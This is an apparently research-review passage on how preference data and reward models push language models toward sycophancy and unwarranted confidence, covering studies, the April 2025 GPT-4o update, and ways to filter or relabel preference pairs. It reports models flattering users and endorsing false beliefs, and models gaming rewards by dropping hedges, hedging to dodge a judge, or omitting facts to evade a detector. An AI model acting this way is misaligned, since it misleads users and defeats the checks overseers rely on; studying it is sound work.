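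Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse its effect on agreement. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimization increases agreement. Beyond a strength of about t = 0.3, the few excellent corrections get enough weight to reduce agreement. Rare, very high-scoring flattery would have the opposite effect.

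For best-of-N, the change is

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of responses matters here, not the size of the score differences.

### Why a majority of wins is not enough

To show how preference labels produce a gap, Shapira and colleagues consider an ideal reward model with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, shows only which of the two is better. The model can learn how the groups compare with each other only from mixed pairs, in which an agreeing response is compared with a correcting one.

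If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the mean reward gap equals the average of

ln(P / (1 − P))

over mixed pairs, where P is the probability that annotators choose the agreeing response. Because this is an average of log-odds and not of win rates, agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.41 for the typical agreeing response and −4.60 for the bad one, which average out to −0.09. The mean gap favors truth.

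The mean gap is less reassuring than it looks, because it determines whether agreement rises or falls only under weak optimization. In this example, a few terrible sycophantic answers lower the average for agreeing responses, but the typical agreeing response still scores above every correction. Stronger selection avoids the terrible answers, so agreement starts to rise once t passes about 0.1, and best-of-N will pick a typical agreeing response whenever the sample contains one.

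Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average log-odds must then exceed a margin of error to guarantee a positive gap. If all win probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 3 percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.33.

Real reward models also apply what they learn from some responses to others. If annotators reward warm wording in pairs where nobody is mistaken, and agreeing responses tend to be warmer, the model can learn to score agreement higher even when the data contains no mixed pairs. Blank and colleagues found that pairs with no overt sycophancy made an Olmo model more likely to abandon correct answers, which suggests that searching a dataset for sycophantic responses can miss the cause of the problem.

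### Sixty-four agreeing and sixty-four correcting responses

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher in practice, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses.

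Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrections scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts favoring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Whether agreement outweighs truth in these reward models therefore depends on the prompt.

A reward model that scored responses at random would favor agreement on about half the prompts. A rate of 30–40% could therefore mean that agreement raises the scores, or that the reward models often fail to detect the truth and respond to something else. The two instructions probably produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from an encouraging tone. They didn't control for length either. Some of the prompts also contain no false belief. In one of three that they drew at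 random, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

They then checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different language model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The theorem already implies that selection follows the reward. The experiment adds evidence that a gap measured on responses written to specification carries over to ordinary responses from another model. A version of that other model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

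A reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful overall but more sycophantic on a third of the questions where users are mistaken.

### When the user is also the judge

Annotators may choose a response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on such data are more sycophantic than models trained on labels from independent annotators, but they didn't test this.

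The evidence from existing datasets is mixed. LMArena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they favored agreement with invalid moral claims by 23 points, which fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF's crowd-workers, who were told to choose as if they had written the requests, picked wrong agreement slightly more often overall. The user's attitude seems to matter too. When LMArena users made an invalid claim but were open to criticism, the more agreeable response trailed by 3.5 points.

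Experiments with users show more directly what people reward when their own conduct is in question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either affirmed the narrator's actions or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

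In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. It left them more convinced they were right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 28% and 10%). A developer collecting feedback from these users would therefore see higher ratings for responses that worked against the purpose of the advice.

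This is a broader kind of sycophancy than endorsing a false belief, since a quarrel with a friend often has no factual answer. Each participant also saw only one kind of response, whereas an annotator comparing a pair sees both. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers did see both, and they mostly chose the correction. Seeing both responses may help people notice flattery, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

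Users can also fail to notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with two chatbots, reports that the vast majority couldn't tell the chatbots' response styles apart. They rated both highly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyableness. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had blamed overfitting for a problem and the participant still disagreed, which the paper treats as relying on the chatbot too little. If most users can't see the difference between the chatbots, their ratings contain little information about truth.

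Asking people what they want may not solve this, because their stated wishes don't always match what they prefer while using a system (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026). AI judges don't automatically avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training with rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness led to about three percentage points more wrong agreement than training with rubrics that suppressed those values.

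### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

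OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes the combined changes in the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

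The mean reward gap helps to explain how adding one signal can have this effect. When a developer adds up weighted rewards, the gaps add up with the same weights. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 points below correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the combined gap is −0.24, and weak optimization reduces sycophancy. With equal weights it is +0.15, and sycophancy grows. Neither signal has to change for the direction to flip. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none.)

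Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one response at a time, so thumbs data differs from preference pairs. But the raters also wrote the prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture about users who judge the answers they receive. It can't confirm the conjecture, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said, in what it called an early assessment, that each change may have played a part.

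Like the training signal, the A/B test before release relied on users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. A small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, as did those of the automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

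### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false stance, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response, where

λ = max(0, (1/t) · ln(m₁ / m₀)).

In the example where agreement scored 1 point more than correction and t was 1, the penalty is 1 point, and the model still agrees 20% of the time after training. If the reward already favors corrections, the penalty is zero. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting responses but not the relative probabilities within each group.

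The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the practical version uses one value for all prompts. This keeps the average rate of sycophancy from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The harder problem is detecting when a response endorses a user's false stance. If the developer wrongly judges the stance to be false, the penalty trains the model to contradict users who are right, which is the error that LMArena voters disliked most. Endorsement can also be hard to recognize, because a response may support a belief by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward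 made best-of-N less sycophantic. They warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors. A model might stop saying "you're right" and instead leave out the fact that shows the user is wrong.

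## Do confident answers beat correct ones?

Many reward models prefer confident answers to correct ones. Fein and colleagues found that the five reward models in their study often scored blunt wrong answers above hedged correct ones. But confidence is harder to call spurious than length or bold type, because a speaker who hedges only when unsure gives the listener useful information. Confidence becomes spurious when the speaker sounds more certain than their knowledge justifies.

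### How much information a hedge carries

A hedge in a language model's answer is a weak sign that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version without a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. Answers with a hedge like "I think" or "might" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

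Suppose an annotator who knows nothing about the subject compares a right answer with a wrong one, and only one of them contains a hedge. At these rates, the answer without the hedge is right about 72% of the time, so it is sensible to choose it. A reward model that couldn't check facts either would be justified in taking about 1 point off for a hedge, since ln(72/28) is 0.94, but one that could check them wouldn't need the hedge as evidence.

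During optimization, a language model can raise its score by dropping "I think" without learning any facts. Once it does so everywhere, a missing hedge is no longer evidence that an answer is correct.

Fein and colleagues propose a ranking for a reward model that is capable of judging the answers:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

A hedge should therefore lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong answer's score. The toy reward model from the earlier examples can't do this, because it gives each feature a fixed weight. A negative weight on hedging ranks direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and a positive weight ranks hedged correct answers above direct correct ones. The best the model can do is ignore hedges. To put all four kinds of answer in the right order, a reward model has to let the effect of a hedge depend on whether the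 answer is correct.

Such a reward would also teach a language model when to hedge. Suppose the four kinds of answer score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has an answer that is right with probability p. Stating the answer directly earns 3p points on average and hedging earns 1 + p, so hedging scores higher when p is below one half.

### A blunt wrong answer against a hedged correct one

Fein and colleagues tested the ranking with questions from four benchmarks covering math, general knowledge and reasoning. Direct answers began "The answer is", and hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The first two percentage columns are averages over the four benchmarks, and an ideal reward model would score well above 50% in both.

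| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats blunt wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats blunt wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

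Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the blunt wrong answer scored higher than the hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy was already low, and it had already failed to distinguish correct math solutions from incorrect ones of similar length.

The second column shows that the penalty was often larger than the reward for being correct. The first column can't show this on its own because, as with bold type, even a tiny penalty could produce a lopsided win rate.

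Fein and colleagues also checked whether the penalty for hedging changed when the reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones. On the math questions it mostly didn't. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer higher almost every time, regardless of how it had ranked that answer. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. It scored the direct version higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. That is roughly how a reward model should behave, so at least one of these models can treat hedges sensibly on some material.

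A blanket penalty on hedging may have hidden the same ability in the other models. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the representation before the model computed its score. The loss of accuracy fell to less than 2 points in every model. Each model now tended to favor the direct version when it had identified the correct answer and the hedged version when it had not, though not on every benchmark. These results come from one hedging phrase and very short answers, so the size of the penalty may differ for a doubt expressed halfway through a long reply.

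Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took existing pairs from a reward-model benchmark and added a line to each response stating a random confidence score from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the benchmark labeled the response as rejected. When the chosen response got a low score and the rejected one a high score, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

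Fein and colleagues ran a version of this test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured whether a reward model favored higher confidence on the questions where it could identify the correct answer. The correlation ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing the confidence directions raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the directions evidently held information about correctness as well as a preference for confidence, so removing them fully discarded both. Removing half of the component left that model's correlation unchanged.

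### Annotators who miss errors

The labels are an obvious place to look for the source of this preference. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how tone affects the errors that annotators notice. They instructed five language models of the time to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of responses marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

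| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three styles in exactly the opposite order. The second column rests on only about 60 responses per style, so the true error rates of cautious and assertive responses may be closer than they look. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for the small sample to explain. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, so they could probably have caught many of these errors. An annotator who only has to pick the better response has even less reason to look anything up.

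Separate annotators scored the same responses for overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because good responses may come across as more assertive. Caution also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and when a prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious response explained how to make regular gin instead. Annotators who mark down a response like that are penalizing a real error rather than its tone.

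Readers take an answer as confident even when it has no emphatic language. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game. The players saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain it's", but on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

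In another version, new participants played 50 rounds and got feedback after each one. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers, and another saw five correct answers with needless hedges. In the remaining 30, the AI's wording matched its accuracy. During those 30 rounds, the group that had seen needless hedges made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the group that had seen confident errors. If this holds outside the game, confident errors do more lasting damage to users' judgment than needless hedges.

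### Reward models that exaggerate the cue

Zhou and colleagues also compared a reward model with the labels it learned from. They searched four preference datasets for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose both hedged and emphatically certain responses 9% less often than plain ones. One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, where Movva and colleagues later found a penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting.

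Zhou and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues tested two years later. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means that a plain reply should win 99.7% of comparisons with a hedged one. The annotators' preference was slight by comparison, and the hedges in Sadi and colleagues' data would justify a gap of only 1 point, about a sixth as large.

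Part of the difference comes from the test, where a phrase like "I'm not sure, maybe" makes up most of a one-line reply about a capital city. In the training data, it might be a few words in a long response. The comparison therefore can't measure the exaggeration precisely, but it shows the same order of preference in both places, with plain text first and hedges last. This order suggests that these reward models favor an absence of doubt more than expressed certainty. Leng and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since they compared high confidence scores with low ones but never with no score at all.

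A language model acting as a judge can penalize hedges even when it is given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five such judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct. The judges only had to compare two answers, so a hedge added no evidence. The smallest open judge, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without a hedge but only 47.8% when one was added. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", were strong enough that a weak judge might have mistaken the response for a refusal. Human judges went by correctness, whether or not the response was hedged.

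People who know the right answer can look past the wording, so better-informed annotators, or annotators with time to check, should produce less biased labels. But that wouldn't be enough to fix a reward model that turns a slight preference for confident wording into a penalty of several points, or an AI judge that marks down a correct answer because it begins with "I'm not sure".

### When the labels favor hedging

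Preference training doesn't inherently favor confidence. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built preference data that favored hedging instead. They collected responses to prompts with instructions that a script can check, and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they sounded confident or hedged. Most pairs contained a correct response and an incorrect one in the same style. The rest contained a confident response and a hedged one that were equally correct or equally incorrect, with the hedged one labeled as chosen. These hedging pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another.

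Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. With 20% hedging pairs, the language model got better at following instructions and then worse, while using more and more hedging words. Asked a riddle about a place that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, it first answered that it was a casino, possibly a nightclub or a bar, but most likely a casino. Later in training, it added "possibly" to one clause after another. With 10% hedging pairs, the language model hedged less conspicuously, but its performance on the task still declined.

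A small share of pairs had this much influence probably because nothing in the data contradicted them, as with the formatted pairs that Zhang and colleagues added. No pair contrasted a hedged wrong response with a confident correct one, so the reward model never had to learn whether correctness or hedging should count for more. A language model can also add hedges much more easily than it can produce a correct solution.

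The paper's remedy changes the scores instead of the data. It estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model several times with a few randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. It then gives the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to tell apart. This removes the small bonus for one more hedge but tends to preserve the larger difference between solving and failing the task. With this change, the language model hedged less and performed as well on the task as before. The method depends on the spurious bonus being small, so it would do little against a penalty as large as the one Zhou and colleagues measured.

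Hedging can also increase reward even when no label favors it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. It includes a safeguard against gaming the judge through systematic hedging, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as wrong. A caption can contain some uncertain phrases without penalty, with more allowed in longer captions. Each phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by roughly 40%.

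Whether a reward model favors confidence or doubt therefore depends on its data and on how the judge treats errors. Developers can also shift the balance by accident. For example, penalizing length can make a model overconfident.

### Labels that depend on correctness

A dataset that always favors confident wording, or always favors hedges, can't teach a model when each is appropriate. Leng and colleagues built a dataset that sometimes favors high confidence and sometimes low. They took pairs of responses with a clear difference in quality and made two versions of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The high-confidence version wins if the response was the chosen one in its original pair, and the low-confidence version wins if it was the rejected one. High confidence therefore wins exactly half of the comparisons, so a reward model gains nothing by giving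 it a fixed bonus. The model can predict these labels only if it ties the value of confidence to the quality of the response.

Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on this data and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best comparison is with a second run that used the same prompts and reinforcement-learning algorithm but the original reward model. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When the models answered without reasoning first, the new reward model gave a lower calibration error on all six benchmarks. The error fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on a test of common sense, for example, and from 0.55 to 0.40 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Since only the reward model differed between the runs, the original reward model's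 preference for high confidence scores must have caused part of the overconfidence.

Preference labels give the approach a weakness, because a rejected response isn't always wrong. If both responses to a question are correct and the annotator preferred the clearer one, this data teaches the reward model that the less clear one should have expressed doubt.

When a script can check the answer, a developer can avoid the problem by scoring the model's stated confidence against whether the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), from a reward for correctness. If the two parts count equally, a language model whose answer is right with probability p maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². The paper considers the worry that a model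 might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong and report zero confidence, which would make its calibration perfect. Under this formula, such an answer gets a reward of zero, and the expected reward rises as p increases.

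## What happens when suspect pairs are filtered out or relabelled?

A developer who suspects that formatting has outweighed correctness can delete or relabel some of the pairs and train again. Whether this helps depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. Choosing them by a named feature, such as formatting, can reduce that feature's weight. It is riskier to use a trained model's confidence, because that confidence comes mostly from whichever feature the model relies on most.

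### Repairing the 1,000 pairs

In the original 1,000-pair example, training gives correctness a weight of 0.62 and formatting a weight of 1.39. The table shows what the same toy model learns after five different changes to the data. A "formatted win" is a formatting pair where the annotators chose the formatted answer, and a "plain win" is one where they chose the plain answer.

| Change | Pairs left | Correctness weight | Formatting weight |
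|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| Delete all 700 formatting pairs | 300 | 0.62 | stays at its starting value |
| Keep the 560 pairs with the largest margins | 560 | stays at its starting value | grows without limit |
| Delete the 140 plain wins | 860 | 0.62 | grows without limit |
| Flip the labels of 210 formatted wins | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Delete 420 formatted wins | 580 | 0.62 | 0 |

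Deleting the formatting pairs removes 70% of the data but no information about correctness, since the two answers in each of those pairs were equally correct. It doesn't teach the model to ignore formatting, however, because the remaining pairs leave the formatting weight at its initial value. That value is zero in the toy model, but a language model that already overused bullet points would keep doing so.

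Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins does the most damage. The fitted model's margin, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is 1.39 for the 560 formatted wins, 0.62 for the 130 pairs in which the correct answer won, and zero or less for everything else. A developer who keeps the top 56% to train on clear preferences gets all the formatted wins and no pairs that bear on correctness.

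Deleting the 140 plain wins makes formatting a perfect predictor of the label wherever the two answers differ in formatting, so its weight never stops growing during training. After a hundred steps on the whole dataset with a step size of 1, the weight is about 4.1, and a wrong formatted answer beats a correct plain one 97% of the time, up from 68%. The deleted pairs can look like noise because the model had assigned each of their labels a probability of only 20%.

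Flipping 210 labels splits the formatting pairs evenly, 350 to 350, so training no longer pushes the model to reward formatting. However, no annotator gave those 210 new labels. Deleting 420 pairs that the formatted response won leads to the same weights using only labels from annotators, but leaves far fewer pairs.

Deleting the labels that contradict a model's predictions can do harm even when the model correctly gives correctness more weight than formatting. With the changed counts from the earlier example, the final weights were 1.39 for correctness and 0.85 for formatting. Suppose the developer deletes the 250 pairs whose labels contradict this model, which are 40 wins for wrong answers and 210 for plain ones. Each feature now predicts the label of every remaining pair whose answers differ on that feature, so both weights grow without limit. The formatting weight grows faster because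 formatting has 490 pairs and correctness has 160, and its lead approaches ln(490/160) = 1.12. The deleted labels were the only evidence that formatting was less reliable than correctness, so without them the feature with more pairs gets the larger weight.

These repairs are less precise on real pairs, which rarely differ in only one feature. In the egg example, the formatted answer was also the correct one, so flipping that pair to balance formatting would teach the model that an egg needs four minutes for a hard yolk. Balancing can also create a bias where none existed. In the earlier example where annotators ignored formatting but better answers tended to have it, formatted answers won 300 of 500 pairs and the fitted weight on formatting was zero. If a developer evens the split by flipping 50 of those wins at random, or deleting 100, the small-margin equation gives formatting a weight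 of about −0.4.

### Balancing by length

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the preference data for their 2023 reward models. They first balanced the data by length, grouping pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens and discarding pairs until the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. Given how often the longer response was chosen in the original data, this must have removed at least 11% of the pairs from WebGPT, 19% from Stack and 26% from RLCD.

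The second change filtered pairs by the reward model's own confidence, on the idea that a small set of easy, high-margin pairs might be teaching the model to rely on length. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for five passes through the data and averaged each pair's margin over the last four. They then trained a new model on about half of the pairs. They tried several cut-offs and report the results for training on low-confidence pairs.

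The third change added pairs instead of removing them. In each new pair, a response that had lost the original comparison won against a response to some other prompt. These pairs reward relevance and amounted to a quarter of the original data. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and length among responses to the same prompt:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
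|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the link with length on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Some of that loss may be harmless. If the evaluation labels also favour longer responses, a model that stops rewarding length will misjudge some pairs it had got right only because the preferred response was longer. But accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, which is close to chance, while the balanced Stack model was still well above chance.

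Reinforcement learning with the balanced Stack model shortened responses from 203 tokens to 148. Simulated annotators preferred these responses to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same procedure won only 44% of comparisons.

The correlation on RLCD hardly moved, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that its length bias is harder to remove. Another possible explanation is that longer responses contain more of something else that the model rewards. Balancing ensures only that length alone doesn't predict the label, so in that case scores would still rise with length.

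Training on low-confidence pairs lowered accuracy on all three datasets and barely changed the correlation on WebGPT. Removing the easy pairs from RLCD left a model with uniformly small margins, much like the WebGPT model. Singhal and colleagues also did the opposite, dropping the pairs with margins near zero and training on the rest. The new model's margins showed the same pattern as before, and the researchers suggest that the remaining pairs inherently tend to teach a preference for length.

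### Relabeling refusals in LMArena

Flipping labels worked much better in an experiment by Movva and colleagues, who had found that LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2. The model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part, where random guessing would score 25%.

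They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the refusal feature appeared, flipped the labels of the top pairs, and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose as they flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% at the maximum of 1,000, a gain of 37 percentage points. Its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including math and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The 1,000 pairs were a small part of the data, which came from two LMArena releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons.

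Movva and colleagues don't report a run that deleted the same pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from removing bad labels and how much from adding good ones. The toy example suggests the difference between deleting and flipping could be large, because deleting pairs can stop the data from penalizing refusals, but only flipped labels reward them. Deletion probably wouldn't have raised the score so far above chance unless the starting model or the remaining pairs already favored refusing unsafe requests.

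Nobody gave the flipped labels, but the reason for overruling the voters was that the refusals were mostly correct, and it didn't depend on a model's confidence. A developer who flips 210 formatted wins at random to get an even split has no such reason for any single pair.

The same flips also affect how LMArena ranks models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

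### Delete or flip?

Deleting suspect pairs is usually safer than relabelling them when a developer can't say exactly what is wrong with them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used for cleaning.

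Two of the methods are especially relevant here. In the first, a committee of six public reward models votes on each pair, and a label counts as wrong if more than half of them disagree with it. The second trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and treats the pairs with the lowest average margins as mislabeled. These are the average scores of the trained models:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
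|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Own margins, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own margins, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Deleting suspect pairs worked better than flipping their labels in seven of the eight comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Both responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither ranking was right. Other rejected pairs had been labeled correctly, and flipping them added errors. The LMArena refusal pairs, by contrast, shared one known fault that flipping the label fixed.

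Filtering by the dataset's own margins is the real counterpart of deleting the 140 plain wins, and it helped little. Yeh and Li picked the best of four deletion rates for each dataset, yet the average score rose only slightly on three datasets and fell on UltraFeedback, where every rate from 10% to 40% gave a lower score than no cleaning. The method did better when GPT-4o compared responses directly, but the reported win rate counts ties in the cleaned model's favor.

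Yeh and Li credit the committee's success to its use of several judges. The judges had also been trained on other data, so they were less likely to share the strongest feature of the dataset they were cleaning. But they may share other biases. If most of them score lists higher, they will vote to remove pairs in which a plainer response won, and the reward model that grades the result may score it higher for the same reason. The paper's main text doesn't report the length or formatting of the remaining pairs, so this can't be ruled out.

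### Large margins or small ones

Some developers filter by margin to save computation, not because they suspect any particular label. The advice on which margins to keep is contradictory. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues for large margins on theoretical grounds, showing that DPO converges faster on pairs where the reward and the language model's own probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction. But faster convergence helps only if those differences reflect the target property.

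Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) make the opposite case in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They calculate each pair's margin with a model already trained on preference data and keep roughly the 10% with the smallest margins. They argue that the model is least certain about pairs with margins near zero, so these pairs produce larger updates than pairs it already ranks correctly. Models trained on the selected pairs did better than models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

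The rule ranks margins by signed value, so the most negative come first. In the toy example, the first 100 pairs would all be plain wins, and a model trained only on those would learn to penalize formatting without limit. The example exaggerates the danger, because Qi and colleagues usually take the margins from a different model than the one they train. But it shows that selecting small margins can reverse a bias instead of removing it.

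Ranking by distance from zero works better. The 300 pairs closest to zero would be the 100 that differ in neither feature and the 200 that differ in correctness, so keeping only those would delete all the formatting pairs. But this works only because formatting has the larger weight. With the changed counts, the same rule would keep the formatting pairs and delete the correctness pairs first. The developer would need to know which feature has the larger weight before choosing the rule.

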